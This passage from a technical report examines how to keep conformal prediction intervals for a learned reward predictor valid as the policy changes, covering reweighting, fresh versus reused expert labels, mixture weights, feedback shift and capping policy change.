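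They also considered training a neural network to predict the policy ratio from the starting state and return. Because the ratios are so unequal over long episodes, the network tends to learn to output zero for every input. Their experiments used the group averages.

The experiments simulate a warehouse that holds up to ten items. At each step, the agent decides how many items to order and then faces random demand. The behaviour policy orders at random 40% of the time and otherwise follows a good policy. The target policies do the same, but with rates of random ordering between 15% and 65%. Episodes have 20 or 40 steps, and the target coverage is 90%.

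Taufiq and colleagues' score centres the interval on the behaviour policy's typical return. If the new policy's returns are higher, the interval has to widen in both directions to reach them. Foffano and colleagues set separate thresholds for returns that are too low and too high, allowing a miss rate of α/2 on each side, so the interval can shift towards the new policy's returns instead. At 20 steps, the single-threshold intervals kept their coverage by growing longer, while the two-sided method gave better coverage with shorter intervals. A method that estimated the quantiles by importance sampling, without the conformal step, lost coverage as the policies diverged, especially at 40 steps.

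Two-sided thresholds are harder to use when labels are few. Each side of a 90% interval allows only a 5% miss rate, so a finite threshold requires about 19 labels per unit of test weight, compared with nine for a one-sided threshold.

### Subsampling instead of modelling outcomes

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, a 2022 paper with nearly the same title as the one by Taufiq and colleagues, avoids modelling the outcome. It selects a subset of calibration episodes that looks as if the target policy had chosen the actions.

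The simplest way is to draw an action from the target policy for each calibration episode and keep the episode if the recorded action matches, but the behaviour policy's action probabilities still affect which episodes remain. Suppose again that the behaviour policy opens with A in 90% of episodes and B in 10%, and the target policy opens with A in 20% and B in 80%. Matches occur in proportion to 0.9 × 0.2 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 for B, so 69% of the remaining episodes would open with A, compared with 20% under the target policy.

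The paper instead draws the matching action with probability proportional to its policy ratio, which is 0.22 for A and 8 for B. Multiplying these ratios by the behaviour policy's probabilities gives 0.2 and 0.8, which are the target policy's probabilities. Some contexts are more likely than others to produce a match, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for that. Coverage is exact in finite samples when the behaviour policy is known. In a simulation with 500 calibration points, a poor outcome model made the direct weighting method fail, but this method still reached its target coverage.

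The method's drawback is that it discards labels. In this example it keeps about 12% of the episodes, so 50 labels leave about six, too few for a finite 90% interval. The paper extends the method to several decisions with a reward at the end, where an episode must match at every step. In the ten-step example, half of the episodes match at each step, so only one in 1,024 matches at all ten. A variant keeps every episode and uses importance weights instead of random selection. The paper reports that this is much more efficient when few episodes match.

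### Continuous states and simulated episodes

When states are continuous, no two episodes have exactly the same starting state and return, so *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) averages the policy ratios over episodes with similar values. It also uses simulated episodes from a learned model. It computes a conformal interval for the difference between real and simulated returns, and adds this interval to the model's average return under the new policy.

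Each real episode is paired with simulated ones. Before averaging, the weight of a pair is the product of both policy ratios. In the ten-step example, this product would raise 1 + χ² from 9.3 to 87, so averaging would have much more variance to remove.

Averaging over a wider neighbourhood reduces noise but mixes episodes whose true weights differ. Mandyam and colleagues bound the resulting loss of coverage under smoothness assumptions. With five state variables, halving the neighbourhood width multiplies the bound's noise term by 512, and offsetting that increase takes about 260,000 times as many episodes. In practice, they also clip the largest policy ratios, which adds bias that their theorem does not account for. They report that their intervals covered the true policy values in tests on inventory management, robotics and healthcare.

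### Using the intervals to choose an action

An interval computed before an episode can also help an agent choose an action. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, show that separate 90% coverage for each action is not enough for this purpose. An agent that picks the action whose interval has the best lower end will tend to pick intervals that are too optimistic, and with two actions the chosen interval could miss up to 20% of the time. Their two-stage weighted method guarantees coverage for the outcome of the action the agent chooses using the intervals.

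### What the tests leave open for a few dozen labels

These tests used far more labels than an expert is likely to provide. Taufiq and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 points, and *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* used 500 in its main illustration. Foffano and colleagues do not report how many they used. Pournaderi calibrated on 500 or 200 points and used at least 1,000 more labelled points to learn the features.

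With 200 calibration points instead of 500, the nonlinear simulation already looked worse. At the largest shift, 52.6% of the intervals were infinite with full weighting and 22.1% with three learned features. A rough estimate for the main simulation with 30 points assumes that the total calibration weight equals its average. Under that assumption, 78% of the intervals would be infinite with full weights and 57% with the one true feature. The same calculation with 500 points gives 36% and 8%, close to the measured values. Most samples of 30 have less total weight than the average, so the real figures would probably be higher.

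At a smaller shift, where χ² is 8.5 before the reduction, the calculation for 30 labels gives 48% and 27%. Averaging would still help, but the developer would have to know the right feature in advance, and no experiment here shows that a few dozen labels are enough to learn it.

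## Choosing which episodes to label as the policy changes

Averaging the weights helps only a developer who already knows which features matter. The developer can instead have the expert grade some of the current policy's episodes. These labels need no weights, because they come from the same distribution as the test episodes. Nine of them, drawn at random, give every test episode a finite 90% interval. In the ten-step example, an episode with ten first actions would need about 519 old labels to get a finite interval. At the *OSReward* labelling rate, nine labels take about seven hours of expert time, and 519 take about 400 hours.

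### What nine fresh labels provide

With only nine labels, the intervals are still wide and their realised coverage is uncertain. In the experiments in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025), coverage also became less stable and prediction sets grew as the number of labelled calibration points fell. The paper proposes adding unlabelled cases to the calibration set to make the results more stable.

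Fresh labels also work where reweighting cannot, for example after the expert's standard changes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets that must cover each class of label separately. It proves a lower bound on how many labels from the new distribution a developer needs when nothing links that distribution to the old one. The proof changes the error quantiles by altering only the labels, so more unlabelled data would not help.

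### How soon fresh labels go out of date

Labels collected under the current policy need reweighting after the next update. Suppose the policy in the ten-step example raises the probability of the first action again, from 0.75 to 0.80. The largest policy ratio is only (0.80/0.75)¹⁰ = 1.9, but nine labels are no longer enough to keep every interval finite. If their weights sum to 9, the average total, every test episode with a weight above 1 gets an infinite interval. These episodes, which have eight or more first actions, make up 68% of the new policy's output. Keeping all the intervals finite after this update takes about 18 labels.

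The same reasoning shows when reuse saves labels. Let r be the largest policy ratio after m updates. One batch of about 9r labels then gives finite intervals for the original policy and the m later versions, provided that no earlier version had a larger ratio. Grading nine fresh episodes for each version takes 9(m + 1) labels, so reuse takes fewer labels only if r is below m + 1. For the update above, r is 1.9, so reuse takes about 17 labels instead of 18. A second update of the same size would bring r to 3.6, and reuse would then take about 32 labels instead of 27. Reuse saves more labels when updates are much smaller than this.

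Using the nine labels without weights keeps the intervals finite but can lower coverage. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by n/(n + 1) × (2d − d²), where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. Here d is 0.15, so coverage could fall by up to 25 percentage points. Lei and Candès's bound for wrong weights is tighter here, at 15 points. The robot paper also suggests comparing each new labelled case with the earlier ones and starting a separate calibration set when a running test statistic indicates a shift.

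### Weights for a mixture of old and fresh labels

The developer can also combine the two kinds of label. Suppose a share η of the calibration episodes comes from the current policy and the rest from the behaviour policy. Together they follow the mixture ηP + (1 − η)P_b, so an episode with policy ratio w has the weight

P/(ηP + (1 − η)P_b) = w/(ηw + 1 − η).

The denominator is at least ηw, so no weight exceeds 1/η. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) notes that such weights are bounded when the target policy is among the policies that supplied the data. The formula is the same whichever policy produced the episode. This way of combining sources is called the balance heuristic, and *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes its variance as nearly optimal.

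With 36 labels and η = 0.25, no weight exceeds 4. The weights average 1, so their total averages 36. When the total is 36, every 90% interval is finite because no weight exceeds one ninth of the total. But nine of the 36 labels are fresh, and those nine alone would also give finite 90% intervals.

The 27 old labels mainly add precision. Combining them with the fresh labels gives a mean squared weight of 2.2 and so a population effective sample size of 16.5, compared with 9 for the fresh labels alone and 2.9 for the old ones alone. Most of the added evidence is about the kinds of episode the behaviour policy often produced. On average, the old labels include about nine episodes with six or seven first actions, but only one or two with eight or more.

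Old labels can also make up for a shortage of fresh ones. When the total weight is at its average, a test episode with policy ratio w gets a finite 90% interval if

(fresh labels) + (old labels)/w ≥ 9.

For that test episode, each old label counts as 1/w of a fresh one.

| First actions in the test episode | Policy ratio | Mixture weight at η = 0.25 | Fresh labels that 27 old ones replace | Fresh labels still needed |
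|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.14 | 1.66 | 12.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.41 | 2.72 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 19.2 | 3.46 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 3.80 | 0.5 | 9 |

Five fresh labels alone are too few to give finite 90% intervals. Adding 27 old labels gives finite intervals for episodes with up to eight first actions, which make up 76% of the current policy's output. Mixing old and fresh labels therefore helps most when the expert has time to label a few new episodes but not the nine needed to get finite intervals from fresh labels alone.

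### Why fixed batches are not a random sample

These calculations treat the 36 episodes as independent draws from the mixture, so the number of fresh episodes would vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 2.6. In practice the developer labels exactly nine fresh episodes, which makes the episodes slightly dependent, because if one is fresh, the others are less likely to be. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) equates the balance heuristic with stratified sampling from the mixture, in which each source supplies a fixed number of draws.

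The dependence weakens the conformal guarantee. Ying and colleagues prove that coverage can fall by up to the total variation distance between the fixed batches and an independent sample, a distance they say is generally hard to control. The total weight also varies, and in about 37% of samples with nine fresh and 27 old episodes, it is too small to give a finite interval for a test episode with ten first actions.

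Exact weights solve both problems. Shuffling the 36 calibration episodes together with the test episode gives a set of 37, ten of which come from the current policy. Each of those ten is equally likely to be the test episode. An episode's share of the total weight is therefore one tenth of the probability that the current policy produced it, given the whole shuffled set. No share can exceed 10%, so the 90% interval is always finite.

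Episode i's share is proportional to its policy ratio times a sum over every way of choosing nine of the other 36 episodes. Each term in the sum is the product of the nine chosen episodes' policy ratios. The shares are then scaled to add up to 1 over all 37 episodes. The sum has 94 million terms, but a program can compute it quickly by adding one episode at a time and keeping ten running totals.

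Lei and Candès considered exact weights impractical for data from several sources, and Ying and colleagues agree. The weights are easy to compute with two policies, but each further policy multiplies the number of running totals required. Ten later batches of nine labels each would require ten billion running totals.

### Combining labels from several earlier policies

Ying and colleagues propose two simpler methods for several sources. The first, selective Bonferroni, uses unlabelled data to choose a few batches. It starts with the batch that gives finite intervals to the most test cases, then adds the one that helps most with the remaining cases. It builds an interval from each of the K chosen batches at miscoverage level α/K and reports the overlap of all K intervals. The probability that any of the K intervals misses the true value is at most α, so the overlap contains it with probability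 at least 1 − α.

This method needs too many labels for most reward predictors. With two batches, each interval must have 95% coverage, which takes at least 19 labels instead of nine, so a batch of nine fresh labels would produce only infinite intervals. A majority vote among the batches would be no better, because the result is infinite whenever most of the intervals are.

The second method pools all the batches and uses mixture weights, and it accepts the small loss of coverage from fixed batches. Ying and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with two to ten sources, ten strongly correlated inputs and estimated weights. Pooling gave finite intervals for 92% of test points, and those intervals covered the true value 90.6% of the time. Selective Bonferroni with up to three sources gave finite intervals for only 44%, and these were 29% longer on average.

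### Labelling only the episodes with infinite intervals

If the expert grades only the episodes whose intervals are infinite, the resulting intervals may not be valid for the current policy's output as a whole, because the graded episodes are not a random sample of it. With the 20 old labels from earlier, the episodes with infinite intervals are those with seven or more first actions. Nine grades from this group give valid 90% intervals for the group. But suppose the predictor's error is below 0.05 on these episodes and above 0.1 on all others. Intervals based on the nine grades would then miss every episode with six or fewer first actions, and overall coverage would be about 70%.

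The correction is to include the labelling probability in the weight. If the developer sends an episode τ to the expert with probability g(τ), the graded episodes follow a distribution proportional to P(τ) × g(τ), and the correct weight is proportional to 1/g(τ). The developer has to set the probabilities in advance and record them, since nobody can work out g(τ) afterwards for episodes that someone picked because they looked interesting.

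In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) use the same correction in active learning, where a model chooses which case to label next. The weight depends on the probability of that choice. Zheng and Jin calibrate only on logged cases in which the recorded action matches the one their learned policy would take, and they correct for this selection using the behaviour policy's probability of that action.

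Selective labelling helps little in the ten-step example. If the developer makes episodes with seven or more first actions four times as likely to be graded as the rest, finite 90% intervals require about 8 labels for these episodes and 30 for the others, compared with 9 for both under random labelling. The favoured episodes already make up 78% of the current policy's output, so a random sample contains plenty of them. Selective labelling makes more sense when a rare kind of episode is important enough to need its own guarantee.

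### When the policy learns from the calibration labels

The methods so far assume that the current policy does not depend on the calibration labels. A developer with few labels may train the reward predictor on all of them and then train the policy on that predictor. If one grade is too generous, the predictor overrates similar episodes, and the policy learns to produce more of them. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The distribution of the label given the input stays the same, but the distribution of test inputs depends on the labelled data.

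The argument with shuffled episodes must then account for retraining. If calibration episode i had been the test episode, the real test episode would have been in the training data, and training would have produced a different policy. The weight of episode i must use its probability under that other policy. Computing the weights means retraining for each combination of calibration episode and possible test grade. With 36 episodes and three possible grades, the developer would have to train about 111 predictors and 111 policies. Fannjiang and colleagues reduce the work for ridge regression and Gaussian processes, whose predictions are linear functions of each label, but their method does not help with a neural network.

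Keeping the calibration labels out of training avoids the problem. The policy then doesn't depend on those labels, so the change of policy is an ordinary covariate shift. Fannjiang and colleagues did this in an experiment on designing virus shell proteins, with 10,000 calibration sequences. A setting from 1 to 7 controlled how strongly the design process favoured high predicted scores. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every setting. Almost no prediction sets were infinite at settings up to 4, but more than 17% were at 7, and the researchers suggest 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise.

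Calibration labels can also influence the policy even if the predictor isn't trained on them. Pan and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses with wide intervals, and those widths depend partly on the calibration errors. The labels also influence the policy when a developer uses intervals to choose between several trained policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that such a choice favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate, and that the earlier coverage guarantees no longer hold. A developer who uses intervals in either way should calibrate the next policy on new labels.

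### Repeated updates

Over many updates, each policy may depend on all the labels so far. Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction can still guarantee coverage, for any joint distribution of the data that has a density, if the weights are computed from the probability of every possible ordering of the data. The number of orderings makes the exact weights hard to compute. If ten updates each add one label to an initial 32, the weights take on the order of 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations, even with the simplifications available for this kind of shift.

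Their practical version uses only the last few updates. Using the last three reduces the count to about 69,000 but makes the weights approximate. They tested this on fluorescent proteins, with 32 initial calibration labels and a neural network as the predictor. Weights based on the last three or four updates kept coverage at its target for all ten rounds. Coverage fell below target without weights and with weights based only on the latest update. The improved method still gave some infinite intervals.

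A small calibration sample can therefore support several rounds of feedback, at least in simulation. The calculation requires the probability that each earlier model would have selected each case if the data had arrived in a different order. For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, computing these probabilities again requires retraining, so keeping the calibration labels separate is much simpler.

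### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can limit the policy to what the labels support instead of adapting the labels to the policy. Prinster and colleagues did this in active learning by capping the probability of selecting any one case. They set the cap as high as possible while keeping every test case's share of the weight below α, using weights that considered only the latest update. Over 70 rounds on four datasets, the cap prevented all infinite intervals without loss of coverage. The predictor's error sometimes fell more slowly at first but ended at a similar level on most datasets. The cap rose as labels accumulated.

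For a policy, this means replacing P with a distribution proportional to min(P, βP_b), so that an episode's relative weight is min(w, β). With the 20 graded episodes, the highest β that makes every 90% interval finite is 0.775. The capped policy takes the first action 6.2 times per episode on average, compared with 5 for the behaviour policy and 7.5 for the current one, so the labels support about half of the change between those two policies. Limiting each action separately would be stricter, because the probability of the first action, if raised equally at every step, could go only from 0.5 to about 0.54 before some episodes needed more than 20 labels.

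To sample from the capped policy, the developer runs the current policy and keeps each episode with probability β/w, or always if w is below β. This keeps 36% of episodes. The method suits written proofs, which the developer can simply discard. It doesn't suit an agent whose actions have lasting effects, because the rejected episodes have already happened. Computing β from the calibration episodes also creates a mild feedback problem. The developer could avoid this by computing β from separate unlabelled episodes, but the calibration sample might then have too little weight for the chosen cap.

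*Conformal Policy Control* uses the same kind of cap to limit an expected loss, such as the share of a policy's actions that break a constraint. It starts from a policy known to be safe and raises the cap β until the weighted loss on old data, plus a worst-case allowance for the next action, would exceed α. Choosing β is part of the calibration, and the guarantee applies to the selected policy. The expected loss can exceed α by a small term that depends on how much β would change if one data point were replaced. The theorem assumes exact weights, but the experiments used approximations.

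In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biomolecular design problem. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints when there was no cap, but with a cap the violation rate followed the limit the experimenters had chosen. Limits above 60% also led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on invalid proposals.

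A developer could apply this method to a reward predictor by counting a loss of 1 for each episode whose error exceeds 0.2, and allowing a loss rate of 10%. Intervals of fixed half-width 0.2 would then cover about 90% of the selected policy's episodes. Twenty labels are too few for this to work well. One of the 20 graded episodes has an error of 0.34, and the method also counts the next episode as a loss, so the loss rate is already 2/21, or 9.5%, under the behaviour policy. The procedure would stop at β = 0.03, where the policy takes the first action 5.2 times per episode instead of 5.

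### A decision procedure

The first four steps below take little or no new expert time, so they come before new labelling.

1. Check whether the old labels are still usable. If the expert's standard has changed, or the environment has changed in an unknown way, go straight to step 5.
2. Compute the weights and the share of infinite intervals. Reweighting is enough if at least 90% of the 90% intervals are finite and no calibration episode holds more than a tenth of the weight. Coverage among the finite intervals is then at least 89% on average, if that share is typical of other calibration samples.
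3. If too many intervals are infinite, look for choices that affect neither the grade nor the predicted reward, and average the weights over them. Do this only if the task itself, or what the expert and predictor can see, rules out an effect.
4. Consider clipping if there are hundreds of labels and the lost mass is far below α.
5. Have the expert grade at least nine random episodes from the current policy, or about 9r if the labels have to last until the largest policy ratio reaches r. Add the old labels with exact weights if they are still usable. If the expert can grade fewer than nine, use the formula for mixed labels to find out which episodes will get finite intervals.
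6. If no expert is available, limit the policy's change to what the old labels support. If that is unacceptable, report that no useful interval is available for the affected episodes, and do not substitute an unweighted one.

A developer with 20 old labels will usually end up at step 5 if the policy has changed as much as the one in the ten-step example.
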